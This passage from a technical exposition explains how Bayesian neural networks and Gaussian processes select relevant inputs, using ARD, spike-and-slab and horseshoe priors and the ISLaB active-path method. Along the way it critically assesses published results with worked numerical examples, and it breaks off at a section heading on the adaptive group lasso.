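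MacKay gave his networks many versions of the weather data, including moving averages over periods from 2.5 to 144 hours, and used ARD to determine which were relevant. In the heating water task, the time of year and the current temperature had the highest relevance. Humidity was relevant as a 72-hour average but not as a current reading. In the solar task, ARD marked all the time-delayed inputs and the time of the week as irrelevant. MacKay wrote that he removed them "without physical comprehension of the problem".

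His entry won. The table gives each entry's typical error as a percentage of the average outcome. For the "ARD off" column, MacKay trained the finished ARD networks further with an ordinary penalty.

| Target | ARD | ARD off | Second-placed entry | Median entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 10.3 | 11.4 | 11.8 | 16.9 |
| Cooling water | 13.0 | 13.5 | 13.0 | 14.8 |
| Heating water | 15.2 | 14.2 | 30.6 | 31.0 |
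| Solar sensor | 3.20 | not reported | 2.75 | 6.19 |

Most of the winning margin came from predicting the heating water data, where the networks did slightly better with ARD off. The win is therefore weaker evidence for the ARD prior than it first appears. The prior helped more clearly on MacKay's own validation data, where switching it off raised the error by between 5% and 30%. Even with ARD off, the networks still used the inputs it had helped to choose. MacKay thought that this help, which led him to include long time delays, may have been ARD's greatest contribution.

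### Lengthscales in Gaussian processes

Neal showed that a Bayesian network with one hidden layer approaches a Gaussian process as the number of hidden units grows, under suitable priors. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. The researcher specifies it by stating how strongly the function's values at two points x and x′ should correlate. With ARD, a common choice is

correlation = exp(−½ Σⱼ (xⱼ − xⱼ′)² / ℓⱼ²)

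Each input has its own lengthscale ℓⱼ, roughly the distance along that input over which the function changes noticeably. A very large lengthscale makes the function almost flat along an input, so ARD uses 1/ℓⱼ to measure the input's relevance.

Cai illustrates this with 120 simulated observations of a function with two inputs, only one of which affected the outcome. Maximising the marginal likelihood gave lengthscales of about 1.7 for the relevant input and 140 for the irrelevant one. With these lengthscales, the function values at two points that differ by 3 in the relevant input alone have a correlation of about 0.21. The same difference in the irrelevant input alone gives a correlation of 0.9998, so the fitted function hardly changes with that input.

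### Where ARD misleads

A lengthscale of 140 is large but finite. In the one-weight example, the variance could reach exactly zero, but fitted Gaussian processes normally give irrelevant inputs small positive relevances. ARD therefore ranks the inputs, and the researcher has to decide where to cut off the ranking. Cai lists several rules, such as a fixed threshold or the largest gap between neighbouring relevances. A more defensible rule is to add an artificial input known to be irrelevant and keep only the real inputs that clearly score above it.

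Choosing a threshold becomes harder as the number of inputs grows. Cai fitted Gaussian processes to 150 observations with three relevant inputs of different strengths, adding more and more irrelevant inputs. With 40 inputs in total, the two strongest still stood out, but the weakest relevant input was almost indistinguishable from the irrelevant ones. In *Fast and Scalable Spike and Slab Variable Selection in High-Dimensional Gaussian Processes*, Dance and Paige (2022) also found that thresholds were unreliable with many inputs and that a poor choice could substantially reduce accuracy.

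Maximising the marginal likelihood can also overfit, because it commits to a single value for each scale. In the one-weight model, an irrelevant input keeps a positive variance whenever its estimate exceeds its standard error, which happens by chance about 32% of the time. A relevant input whose true weight equals the standard error has its variance set to zero about 48% of the time. Jylänki, Nummenmaa and Vehtari (2013), in *Expectation Propagation for Neural Networks with Sparsity-promoting Priors*, warn of the same problem in larger models, where the best single value of a scale may be close to zero even for a relevant input. Neal avoided committing to a single value by averaging over the possible scales. MacKay advised caution when maximising over many scales at once. He considered it safe in the competition because he expected the relevances of his inputs to be roughly independent, an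 assumption that is harder to defend for genes whose expression levels rise and fall together.

ARD also tends to rank inputs with strongly nonlinear effects above inputs with linear effects that are equally useful for prediction. Jylänki and colleagues attribute this to the larger input weights that strongly nonlinear effects need. MacKay's hidden units used the tanh function, which is nearly straight around zero and levels off at −1 and 1. Such a unit can reproduce the line y = x over a moderate range with an input weight of 0.1 and an output weight of 10, since 10 tanh(0.1x) is close to x. A sharp step from −1 to 1 needs a large input weight, such as 5, and an output weight of 1. The squared input weight is then 2,500 times larger for the step than for the line, and ARD's variances follow the squared input weights. Neuron strength also ranks inputs by their first-layer weights, so it can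 be distorted in the same way.

Repeated fits can also rank the inputs differently, because the marginal likelihood may have several local peaks and the result can depend on where the optimisation starts. Even fits with nearly identical predictions can have different lengthscales, because the data may determine only certain combinations of the lengthscales and the function's overall variance. Cai considers the ranking more stable than the lengthscales themselves, and concludes that no general theorem guarantees that thresholding ARD lengthscales finds the relevant inputs.

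### Spike-and-slab priors

ARD can make a weight very small, but its prior has no separate option for leaving the weight out. A spike-and-slab prior adds one. Høyheim and colleagues use it in latent binary Bayesian neural networks, a design they credit to Hubin and Storvik (2019). Each weight has a binary indicator γ, which works as a switch:

a = σ(b + γ₁w₁x₁ + γ₂w₂x₂ + … + γₙwₙxₙ)

The prior for each switch and its weight is

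γ = 1 with probability ψ, otherwise γ = 0

p(w | γ) = γ N(w; 0, τ²) + (1 − γ) δ₀(w)

The spike, δ₀, puts all its probability on exactly zero. The slab is a Gaussian with standard deviation τ, so the weight can take a range of values when the switch is on.

Every pattern of switches defines a different network. The digit-recognition network LeNet-300-100 has 266,200 weights, so there are 2 to the power of 266,200 possible patterns, a number with about 80,000 digits. Bayes' theorem assigns each pattern a posterior probability. A weight's inclusion probability is the sum of the probabilities of all patterns in which its switch is on.

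The one-weight model again allows an exact calculation. With a standard error of 0.1, the inclusion probability depends on the estimate and on both settings of the prior:

| Estimate ŵ | Prior probability ψ | Slab width τ | Inclusion probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 | 90% |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 1 | 49% |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 10 | 47% |
| 0.08 | 0.5 | 1 | 12% |

Lowering ψ reduces the inclusion probability. Widening the slab also reduces it, because a wide slab spreads its probability over large weights that the data rule out. A researcher who chooses a very wide slab to seem neutral therefore favours leaving weights out.

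Høyheim and colleagues turn the probabilities into one network using the median probability model, which keeps every weight whose inclusion probability is above one half. With ψ = 0.5 and τ = 1, this model would keep the estimate of 0.3 and drop the estimate of 0.08. Under either of the other priors in the table, it would drop both.

The rule can fail when several weights could substitute for one another. Suppose three networks each have a posterior probability of one third, and each uses a different single weight. Each weight then has an inclusion probability of one third, so the median probability model keeps none, even though every plausible network has one connection. *Neural Feature Governance* (Seunda Ekwe, Tenga Shako and Fokoué, 2026) addresses this failure with a rule that Fokoué had developed for linear models. This rule finds the most probable number of components and keeps that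 many, choosing those with the highest inclusion probabilities. In the example it would keep one weight, but the choice would be arbitrary because all three have the same inclusion probability.

### The horseshoe prior

The horseshoe prior shrinks weights continuously and has no switch. In its basic form, each weight has a Gaussian prior whose standard deviation is the product of two scales:

w ~ N(0, τ²ζ²), with τ ~ C⁺(0, 1) and ζ ~ C⁺(0, d)

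Here τ is a scale specific to one weight or group of weights, and ζ is a scale they all share. C⁺ is the half-Cauchy distribution, which covers positive numbers and has a very long tail. About 6% of draws from C⁺(0, 1) are below 0.1, and another 6% are above 10. A small shared scale pulls all the weights towards zero, while the long tail allows a few to remain large.

Like ARD, the horseshoe requires the researcher to choose a threshold. Seunda Ekwe and colleagues point out that under any continuous prior, the posterior probability that a given weight is exactly zero is zero. Jantre, Bhattacharya and Maiti (2023), in *Spike-and-slab shrinkage priors for structurally sparse Bayesian neural networks*, criticise earlier horseshoe networks for removing hidden units by ad hoc thresholds. Their own method uses the horseshoe as the slab and adds a spike at zero. They also cap the scale of large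 weights, because the horseshoe's long tail otherwise makes training numerically unstable. On the MNIST digits, this method was more accurate and left fewer hidden units active than a spike with a Gaussian or lasso slab. The comparison supports using the horseshoe to compress a network, but it does not test whether the method finds relevant inputs.

### Variational training

No computer can add up the posterior over so many patterns. Markov chain methods can sample from it, but they are slow. Dance and Paige cite a run time of nearly three hours for a spike-and-slab Gaussian process with 1,000 inputs and only 100 examples. Variational inference uses optimisation instead of sampling. The researcher chooses a family of simple distributions, q, and uses training to search for the member closest to the posterior.

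In a latent binary network, q has three adjustable numbers for each weight: the probability α that the switch is on, and the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the weight when it is on. The mean-field approximation treats each weight, together with its switch, as independent of all the others. The digit network then needs about 800,000 adjustable numbers, which is three times as many as an ordinary network but far fewer than the number of patterns.

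Training measures closeness with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. The posterior itself is unknown, but one can rewrite its divergence from q, as Jantre, Bhattacharya and Maiti (2021), in *Layer Adaptive Node Selection in Bayesian Neural Networks*, do:

KL(q ‖ posterior) = KL(q ‖ prior) − E_q[log p(data | w, γ)] + log p(data)

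The last term is the same for every q, so training can ignore it and minimise the rest. The remaining terms favour networks that make the data probable and penalise moving away from the prior. In *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*, Hinton and van Camp describe an early version of this trade-off, which balances a network's expected squared error against the amount of information in its weights.

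For a single weight, the charge works out as

α log(α/ψ) + (1 − α) log((1 − α)/(1 − ψ)) + α [log(τ/σ) + (σ² + μ²)/(2τ²) − ½]

For the estimate of 0.3 in the earlier table, with ψ = 0.1 and τ = 1, the penalty is about 4.16 if the weight is kept with certainty (α = 1, μ = 0.3, σ = 0.1) and 0.11 if it is dropped with certainty. Keeping the weight is therefore worthwhile only if it raises the expected log-likelihood by at least about 4.05. The actual increase is 4.0, so the weight's inclusion probability was just under one half.

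Gradient training requires the derivatives of the objective with respect to α, μ and σ. Drawing random noise ε and setting w = μ + σε makes the weight change smoothly with μ and σ, so their derivatives are easy to compute. The switch is harder to handle because it jumps between 0 and 1. A tiny change in α almost always leaves a sampled switch unchanged, so the gradient through that switch is zero.

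One solution is relaxation, which replaces the switch during training with a number between 0 and 1. A common form is

γ̃ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(λ + log(u/(1 − u)))/T))

where u is a random number between 0 and 1, λ is the log odds of α, and T is a setting called the temperature. If α is one half and u is 0.7, a temperature of 1 gives γ̃ = 0.7, and a temperature of 0.1 gives 0.9998. A low temperature thus imitates a real switch closely, but it makes the gradients erratic. At a higher temperature, training optimises a network with half-open switches, which differs from the one the researcher will use.

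Local reparameterisation avoids sampling the switches at all. Each hidden unit adds up many terms of the form γwx, and this sum is approximately Gaussian. Its mean and variance follow from the three numbers for each weight:

mean = b + Σⱼ αⱼμⱼxⱼ

variance = Σⱼ xⱼ² [αⱼ(σⱼ² + μⱼ²) − αⱼ²μⱼ²]

The program draws one value from this Gaussian for each hidden unit. Because the mean and variance change smoothly with α, the gradient can pass through the draw. Høyheim and colleagues describe this approach as the more efficient of the two. The Gaussian approximation should be least accurate when a unit has only a few connections left and it is still uncertain whether each is on or off, because the distribution of the sum then has several separate peaks.

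Dance and Paige instead replace the spike in their Gaussian process with a very narrow Gaussian. This makes the calculations easier, but the zeros are again approximate.

The independence assumption can make the resulting probabilities too confident. Suppose a network needs exactly one of two connections, and the posterior gives each a probability of one half. If q also gives each a probability of one half, but independently, it assigns a probability of one quarter to using both connections and one quarter to using neither. The posterior rules out both cases, so the KL divergence is infinite. The best independent approximation therefore gives one connection an inclusion probability of 1 and the other 0, and the choice between them is arbitrary. Høyheim and colleagues describe a richer approximation by Skaaret-Lund and colleagues (2024) that links the weights within a layer, but its switches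 remain independent.

### Weights, hidden units and inputs

What a switch selects depends on where it is placed. Latent binary networks have one switch per weight, so an input drops out only if all of its switches are off. As with random pruning, this is very unlikely unless almost all the switches in the network are off. For an input with 300 connections to have an even chance of being disconnected under the prior, ψ, the prior probability that a switch is on, would have to be about 0.23%. Høyheim and colleagues also let inputs connect directly to later layers, so each input has even more switches that must all be off.

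The 2021 method of Jantre and colleagues puts one switch on each hidden unit. Turning a switch off removes the unit and all its incoming weights. This shrinks the weight matrices and speeds up the network, whereas scattered zeros mainly save storage. The method does little for feature selection, because every remaining hidden unit can still receive every input. If the digit network kept only 24 of the 300 units in its first hidden layer, each pixel would still have 24 connections.

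A prior must act on inputs to select them directly. ARD does this with its scales, and Dance and Paige do it with a spike-and-slab prior on each input's inverse lengthscale. They also reduce the dependence on ψ by giving it a prior and averaging over several settings of the spike and slab. Their method performed as well as a Markov chain version and ran up to 1,000 times faster. Both ARD and their method are Gaussian process methods, but the idea also applies to a neural network if all the first-layer weights of an input share one switch.

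### What an inclusion probability means

An inclusion probability of 90% means that networks using that input or weight account for 90% of the posterior probability, given the data, the prior and the design of the model. The figure usually comes from a variational approximation, which may differ from the exact posterior.

An input can be likely to stay connected even when each of its weights is likely to be off. Suppose an input has 300 weights, each with an inclusion probability of 1%. The median probability model drops all 300 and disconnects the input. But if the weights are switched on independently, as the mean-field approximation assumes, the same fitted distribution implies a 95% probability that at least one is on. Applying the cut-off to inputs instead of weights would therefore keep this input.

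Exact inclusion probabilities would make this problem worse in an ordinary network. Reordering the hidden units leaves the network's function unchanged, so if the prior treats the units alike, the posterior does too. The weights from one input to the 300 hidden units then all have the same inclusion probability. If every plausible network uses just one of these weights, that probability is 1 in 300, and the median probability model would discard the input even though all of those networks use it. Variational training usually avoids this because it settles on one ordering of the units. Its probabilities for individual weights therefore describe one of many equivalent networks. A switch shared by all of an input's weights also avoids the problem, because reordering the hidden units does not affect the switch.

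Even for inputs, a high inclusion probability does not measure the size of an effect. With a standard error of 0.001, a weight of 0.01 has an inclusion probability of almost 100% under the priors in the earlier table, although its effect may be too small to matter. A high probability also does not show that the input influences the outcome, since the input may only be a proxy for an unmeasured cause. Some theorems guarantee that inclusion probabilities approach the right answers as data accumulate, but in a study of a few hundred patients the choice of prior can still determine whether an input's probability is above or below one half.

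## Reading the selected inputs from a sparse Bayesian network

A network with one switch per weight has no switch for a whole input, so a researcher has to infer the selected inputs from the remaining connections. In a June 2026 paper in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, Høyheim and colleagues developed a way to do this using an input-skip latent binary Bayesian neural network (ISLaB). Spike-and-slab training estimates an inclusion probability for each weight, and the researcher then traces which inputs still have a route to the output.

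### Letting inputs skip layers

In an ordinary network, an input reaches the output only by passing through every hidden layer. Even if the true relationship is a straight line, the network has to approximate it with several layers of curved functions. ISLaB feeds a fresh copy of all the inputs into every layer, so a hidden unit computes

a = σ(b + Σₖ γₖwₖhₖ + Σᵢ γᵢwᵢxᵢ)

where the h values come from the previous layer, the x values are the original inputs and each γ is a connection's switch.

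The network in their simulations has four inputs, four hidden layers of 20 units and one output. The first hidden layer receives only the inputs and has 80 weights. Each of the other three receives the previous layer's 20 values and the four inputs, and has 480 weights. The output receives the last hidden layer's 20 values and the four inputs, which adds 24 weights, so the total is 80 + 3 × 480 + 24 = 1,544. Each input has 81 connections, 20 to each hidden layer and one to the output.

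LassoNet also has direct links from inputs to the output, but each input's direct link limits that input's other weights. In ISLaB each link has its own switch, so training can drop an input's direct link and keep a deeper one.

### Active paths and their depth

Some weights that the median probability model keeps have no effect on the output. For example, a connection may lead from an input to a hidden unit that has lost all its outgoing connections. Høyheim and colleagues therefore count only weights on an active path, an unbroken chain of surviving connections from an input to an output.

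One can find these weights in two passes. The first starts at the inputs and marks every unit they reach through surviving connections. The second works backwards from the output in the same way. A connection lies on an active path if the first pass reaches its starting point and the second reaches its end. A unit that no input reaches may still send a number to the output, but that number is the same for every example, so it can be absorbed into the constant b.

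The selected inputs are those with at least one active path. The other inputs cannot affect the median probability model's predictions, but they may still affect the full Bayesian prediction. That prediction averages over many networks drawn from the fitted distribution, some of which may include connections that the median probability model drops.

Counting only active paths also makes networks look sparser. On the MNIST digits, ISLaB kept about 0.09% of its weights, while the method it extends, from *Sparsifying Bayesian neural networks with latent binary variables and normalizing flows* (Skaaret-Lund, Storvik and Hubin, 2023), kept about 10%. Høyheim and colleagues caution that this gap does not necessarily reflect a large difference between the methods, because the earlier count included weights outside active paths.

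The depth of a path is the number of connections between the point where the input enters and the output. A direct link has a depth of one. In a network with four hidden layers, a path that passes through all of them has a depth of five. If no active path is deeper than one, the output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, and the fitted function is linear. (For a classifier, this sum gives the log odds of a class.)

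Greater depth allows a network to learn a curved function but doesn't prove that it has, because a hidden unit can operate in the nearly linear part of its range. Høyheim and colleagues also trained an input-skip network with an L1 penalty. On a linear task, it typically kept eight weights and had paths of depth two. It classified 99.9% of the test examples correctly, as did networks with only two direct links.

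### Simulations with two relevant inputs

The simulations test whether the selected inputs are the right ones. Høyheim and colleagues drew four inputs independently and uniformly between −10 and 10, then mixed the third with the first:

x₃ → ρx₁ + (1 − ρ)x₃

Only x₁ and x₂ affected the outcome. In the linear task, the score was x₁ + x₂ + 100 plus a little noise, and the class depended on whether the score was above its median. The nonlinear task added x₁x₂, x₁² and x₂² to the score. Each network trained on 64,000 examples, and every experiment ran with ten random seeds.

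The mixing value ρ is not itself the correlation between x₁ and x₃. Since the two original inputs are independent and have the same variance, the correlation is

ρ / √(ρ² + (1 − ρ)²)

A mixing value of 0.5 therefore gives a correlation of about 0.71, and 0.9 gives about 0.99. The table shows how often each network selected the irrelevant input x₃. ISLaB has a mean-field variant and a flow variant, which lets the weights within a layer depend on each other.

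| Mixing value | Correlation | Linear task: mean-field | Linear task: flow | Linear task: L1 | Nonlinear task: mean-field | Nonlinear task: flow | Nonlinear task: L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

All three networks selected x₁ and x₂ in every run and never selected x₄. Høyheim and colleagues conclude that their method accurately identifies the true inputs, and that the L1 network, unlike ISLaB, struggles with correlated inputs in the nonlinear task. The table only partly supports these conclusions. At a correlation of 0.71, ISLaB clearly did better than the L1 network on the nonlinear task, but on the linear task the flow variant was wrong in every run, while the L1 network was never wrong. At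 0.99, both ISLaB variants selected the irrelevant input in every run.

The approximation or the training procedure may be responsible for these errors. In most of the simulations, every connection from an input started with an inclusion probability of about 99%, so training had to switch off the unwanted ones. Too little data is an unlikely explanation, because x₃ adds nothing to the prediction once x₁ is known, and 64,000 examples should be plenty to tell them apart even at a correlation of 0.99.

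The selection mistakes did not show up in the accuracy. ISLaB classified at least 99.7% of test examples correctly in the median run at every mixing value, with or without x₃. On the nonlinear task, a purely linear Bayesian model was right only about 55% of the time, little better than guessing, yet it selected exactly x₁ and x₂ in every run at mixing values up to 0.5.

These conditions are also easy, with 16,000 training examples per input and only two irrelevant inputs to reject. Ten runs also leave some uncertainty, because a method that wrongly selected x₃ 26% of the time would still have about a one in twenty chance of never selecting it in ten runs.

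### Whether the network learns its own depth

On the linear task without mixing, ISLaB reduced 1,544 weights to two direct links in every run. On the nonlinear task, the mean-field variant typically kept 45 weights, with a maximum depth of three. Høyheim and colleagues take this as evidence that the method learns from the data how complex the network needs to be.

The initial settings make the linear result less impressive. Connections from hidden units started with inclusion probabilities below 0.1%, while connections from inputs started at about 99%. So before training, the only active paths in the median probability model were the four direct links. The network was already linear, and training only had to remove two of its connections.

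The starting point did not force the final result, however. The mean-field network for the nonlinear task also began with almost all its hidden connections off, and training switched on enough of them to fit the curve. But the two tasks also had different priors. The prior probability that a weight belongs in the model was 0.1% for the linear task and either 1% or 5% for the nonlinear one. With real data, nobody knows beforehand whether the task is linear, so a stronger test would use the same settings for both.

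Høyheim and colleagues varied the starting probabilities in networks that predict the number of rings in the shell of an abalone, a type of shellfish, from its other measurements. Denser starts gave the mean-field variant better predictions and larger final networks, but the flow variant showed no clear pattern. They trained only one network for each range of starting values, so some of the differences may be due to chance, but the starting point clearly can affect which connections survive.

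### Results on real data

The table shows how far ISLaB can shrink a network on the real datasets and how this affects accuracy. Each cell gives the number of weights on active paths (for the horseshoe network, the number of weights remaining), followed by the accuracy. The figures are medians over ten runs, and those for ISLaB and the linear Bayesian model come from their flow variants.

| Dataset | ISLaB's starting weights | ISLaB | Linear Bayesian model | L1 network | Horseshoe network |
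|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 5,580 | 4.5; 96.5% | 5; 98.2% | 9.5; 98.2% | 7; 93.0% |
| Mouse proteins | 62,216 | 98.5; 97.2% | 103; 96.3% | 214.5; 99.1% | 542.5; 99.1% |
| Facial expressions | 969,112 | 24; 58.3% | 28.5; 60.9% | 746.5; 63.9% | 3,370.5; 68.4% |
| MNIST digits | 1,314,640 | 886.5; 96.7% | 606; 91.9% | 12,276; 98.4% | 29,342; 98.0% |

For breast cancer, the task is to classify tumours as malignant or benign from 30 measurements. Every ISLaB network was linear, and the mean-field variant typically used four weights. Because these networks have a single output and only direct links, each weight corresponds to one selected measurement. The test set had only 57 cases, so an accuracy of 96.5% means 55 correct answers and 98.2% means 56. This difference is too small to show whether ISLaB or the linear model is more accurate. The mean-field runs also selected between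 three and six measurements, so they did not all select the same ones.

The hidden layers clearly helped on MNIST, where ISLaB used about 280 more weights than the linear model and was almost five percentage points more accurate. The 935 weights in the paper's headline result are from the largest of the ten flow networks. The median was about 890, or 0.07% of the starting weights. The extreme sparsity reduced accuracy somewhat, as ISLaB misclassified about 330 of the 10,000 test images, compared with about 200 for the horseshoe network and 160 for the L1 network.

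The loss of accuracy was greater for facial expressions. Høyheim and colleagues used the happy, surprised and neutral faces from the FER2013 dataset. According to the class counts in *Facial Expression Recognition with Deep Learning* (2020), a program that always answered "happy" would be right about 47% of the time. ISLaB reached 58% to 60% with 24 weights, about eight per expression, while the horseshoe network reached 68%. All the ISLaB networks were linear, but this does not show that the task is linear, because every connection started with an inclusion probability below 0.3%, and Høyheim and colleagues note that such sparse starts often lead to smaller, less accurate models.

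A version of ISLaB with convolutional layers reached about 75% on the same faces after sparsification, but its active paths no longer show which pixels it uses. A convolutional layer applies the same weight at many positions in the image, so setting that weight to zero does not remove any particular pixel. Høyheim and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations don't yet extend to convolutional or transformer layers, which are standard in modern image recognition.

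### What pictures of selected pixels establish

For the image datasets, Høyheim and colleagues drew the selected pixels over an example image. The pixels that predict a happy face lie mostly around the mouth, and they write that the method "appears to focus on the correct regions". For the digit six, the selected pixels are mainly near the centre of the image. Some are at the lower left, where a six has ink, and others at the upper right, where it usually has none.

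These pictures show which pixels the median probability model can use. However, nobody knows which pixels are relevant, so we can only judge the selection by comparing it with what a person would expect. Some of these expectations are too easy to meet. The border of an MNIST image is almost always black, and a pixel that never changes cannot help a classifier, so almost any reasonable selection method will ignore the border. Han and colleagues found the same concentration in the middle of the image simply by removing small weights.

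*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) shows that a plausible picture proves little. A saliency map shades each pixel by its estimated influence on a network's prediction. The paper compares these maps with the output of an edge detector, which highlights sharp changes in brightness and uses no trained network. Edge detectors can also highlight the parts of an image that seem relevant to the prediction, and the paper concludes that people cannot tell the two apart by eye. ISLaB's pictures do depend on the trained network, but the fact that they look right to a viewer is equally weak evidence about the true function.

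The accuracies on facial expressions suggest that ISLaB's selection leaves out useful pixels. The L1 network, which was also linear, was four to six percentage points more accurate and used about 746 weights. A linear network with three outputs has at most three weights per pixel, so the L1 network used at least 249 pixels, while ISLaB's 24 weights can involve at most 24. The mouth pixels in the picture are therefore probably only a fraction of the relevant ones.

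A pixel can also help a classifier even if it looks irrelevant. Suppose one pixel records a sign of a smile plus the brightness of the room, and a background pixel records only the brightness. Subtracting the second from the first isolates the smile, so a good classifier would use both, although the background pixel alone carries no information about the expression. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) analyses such inputs, called suppressors, which can improve predictions even though they are statistically independent of the outcome. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) adds that suppressors often conflict with an expert's expectations, and that changing them has no effect on the real-world outcome. An expert looking at the picture would probably reject the background pixel, even though the prediction depends on it.

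A better test uses images in which the researcher has chosen the pixels that matter. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to modify existing datasets so that the relevant features are known. *XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) used artificial images with known relevant pixels and found that popular explanation methods often did not significantly outperform random guesses or edge detectors. Neither study tested ISLaB, so the results do not carry over directly, but the same kind of dataset could show whether ISLaB's active paths start from the right pixels.

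Indirect tests are a poor substitute for checking against known answers. One such test, insertion, adds pixels to an image in order of their supposed importance and measures how quickly the network's output responds. In one experiment, *AttributionLab* (2023) ranked eight explanation methods by this test and by their agreement with the pixels known to matter, and the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.02.

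### Exact explanations of single predictions

Active paths describe the whole network. For a single prediction, Høyheim and colleagues also calculate how strongly each input affects the output. This calculation requires hidden units with a piecewise linear activation function such as ReLU, which leaves positive sums unchanged and replaces negative sums with zero.

For any particular example, each ReLU unit is either on, so that it passes on its sum, or off. As long as no unit's sum is exactly zero, a small enough change to the inputs leaves every unit in the same state. Within that small region, the network only multiplies and adds, so its output before any final conversion to a probability is

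f(x) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

Each coefficient βⱼ is the slope of the output with respect to input j, so the gradient gives it. You can also multiply the weights along each path from input j to the output through units that are on, then add the products. *Pathwise Explanation of ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) uses these products to describe each path's contribution.

A network with one hidden unit and one direct link shows how this works:

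f(x₁, x₂) = 2x₁ + 3 max(0, x₁ − x₂)

At x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, the hidden unit is on. The direct path from x₁ contributes 2 and the path through the hidden unit contributes 1 × 3, so the coefficient of x₁ is 5. The coefficient of x₂ is −1 × 3 = −3. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, the unit is off, so the coefficients are 2 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. The zero means that a small change in x₂ has no effect at that point, although the network does use x₂ at other points, such as the first.

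The coefficients are exact only while the units stay in the same state. If x₂ rises from 1 to 5 while x₁ stays at 3, the first set of coefficients predicts 5 × 3 − 3 × 5 = 0, but the hidden unit has switched off by then and the true output is 6. The theorem guarantees that a region with constant coefficients exists around each example but does not give its size.

Høyheim and colleagues trained separate ReLU networks to demonstrate these explanations. On the linear task, three different examples had the same coefficients, as they should. In the abalone network, the coefficient for meat weight differed between three animals because different paths were active. For an image of a seven, the pixels in its top stroke counted in favour of a seven and against a four. The accuracies in the table come from networks with sigmoid hidden units, which are curved everywhere, so the most accurate MNIST network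 does not have exact explanations of this kind. The ReLU network on MNIST used 1,115 weights and was 95.5% accurate.

The explanations would be exact even without sparsity. The proof does not require any weight to be zero, and *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (2018) derives exact linear classifiers for piecewise linear networks in general. A dense ReLU network that reads MNIST digits also has exact coefficients, but there are up to 7,840 per image, one for each pair of pixel and digit. Sparsity reduces the number of coefficients a person has to examine and guarantees that a pixel without an active path has a coefficient of zero for every image.

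ISLaB can also give an interval for each coefficient by repeatedly drawing weights from the fitted distribution. These draws keep the selected connections fixed, so the intervals leave out the uncertainty about which inputs belong in the model. *LBBNN*, a software package that implements the method, includes an example in which a network distinguishes two varieties of raisin using seven measurements. The trained network uses four of them, and for the other three the package reports a coefficient and interval limits of exactly zero. The first of these three has 11 possible connections with an average inclusion probability of 6.7%. If each connection is included independently, there is about a 53% chance that at least one is included, although it would affect the prediction only if it led to the output.

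Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the right explanation depends on its purpose, using credit risk and biological discovery as examples. A rejected loan applicant may want to know what the lender's model did, and ISLaB's coefficients show this for small changes in the inputs. A biologist usually wants to learn about the process that produced the data. In the simulations with a mixing value of 0.9, the gradient would correctly describe how the network uses x₃, even though x₃ has no effect on the true outcome. To trust the selected inputs, the biologist would need some guarantee that active paths lead back to the relevant inputs as data accumulate. Høyheim and colleagues leave that proof to future work.

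## When the selected inputs are provably the right ones

Statisticians have proved selection consistency for several other sparse networks. This means that the probability of selecting exactly the relevant inputs approaches one as the number of training examples grows. The main difficulty in proving this is that no amount of data can determine a network's weights.

### One function, many weight settings

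Reordering hidden units and changing the weights into an unused unit both leave a network's function unchanged. For a layer of 300 units, reordering alone gives 300! equivalent weight settings, a number with 615 digits.

ReLU units allow a further change. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) gives the rule for a unit with incoming weights w, constant b and outgoing weights a:

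(w, b, a) → (αw, αb, a/α), for any α > 0

The function stays the same because multiplying a ReLU unit's sum by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) counts one free factor α per hidden unit, in addition to the reorderings.

A unit with a first-layer weight of 2 and a second-layer weight of 3 contributes 3 × 2x = 6x to the output for a positive input x, and nothing for a negative input. Multiplying the first weight by α = 0.01 and dividing the second by α changes them to 0.02 and 300, but the contribution for positive x is still 300 × 0.02x = 6x. The size of a first-layer weight therefore cannot measure an input's relevance on its own.

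A second input shows how this can mislead a selection method:

f(x₁, x₂) = 3 max(0, 2x₁) + max(0, x₂)

The first-layer weights are 2 for x₁ and 1 for x₂. Rescaling the first unit as before changes them to 0.02 and 1, which reverses the ranking by neuron strength. A cut-off of 0.05 would then discard x₁, even though for positive inputs the output still rises six times as fast with x₁ as with x₂. Neuron attribution avoids this because it uses the derivatives of the function, which rescaling does not change.

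Rescaling also weakens a penalty that applies only to the first layer. In the example, the group lasso term for x₁ falls from 2λ to 0.02λ with no change in the fit, and a smaller α would reduce it further. The penalty can limit the network's use of inputs only if something also constrains the weights in later layers.

### Why the relevant inputs stay the same

None of these changes affects which inputs are relevant, because relevance depends only on the function. The pattern of empty columns in the first-layer matrix is almost as stable. Reordering the units rearranges the rows, and rescaling multiplies each row by a positive number, so neither changes which columns are empty. *A Nonparametric Statistics Approach to Feature Selection in Deep Neural Networks* argues more generally that if the later layers can be any function, one can multiply the first-layer matrix by any invertible matrix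 and let the later layers undo the change. The weights may look completely different afterward, but the same columns are nonzero.

An irrelevant input can have large weights into a unit whose outgoing weights are all zero, so its column can be nonzero even though it has no effect on the output. Dinh and Ho show that such a column can always be set to zero without changing the function. If the output does not depend on an input x₃, setting x₃ to zero leaves the output unchanged, and this has the same effect as deleting the weights on x₃. Some of the weight settings that compute the true function therefore have nonzero columns for exactly the relevant inputs, and a selection method has to find one of these settings.

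### The adaptive group lasso theorem

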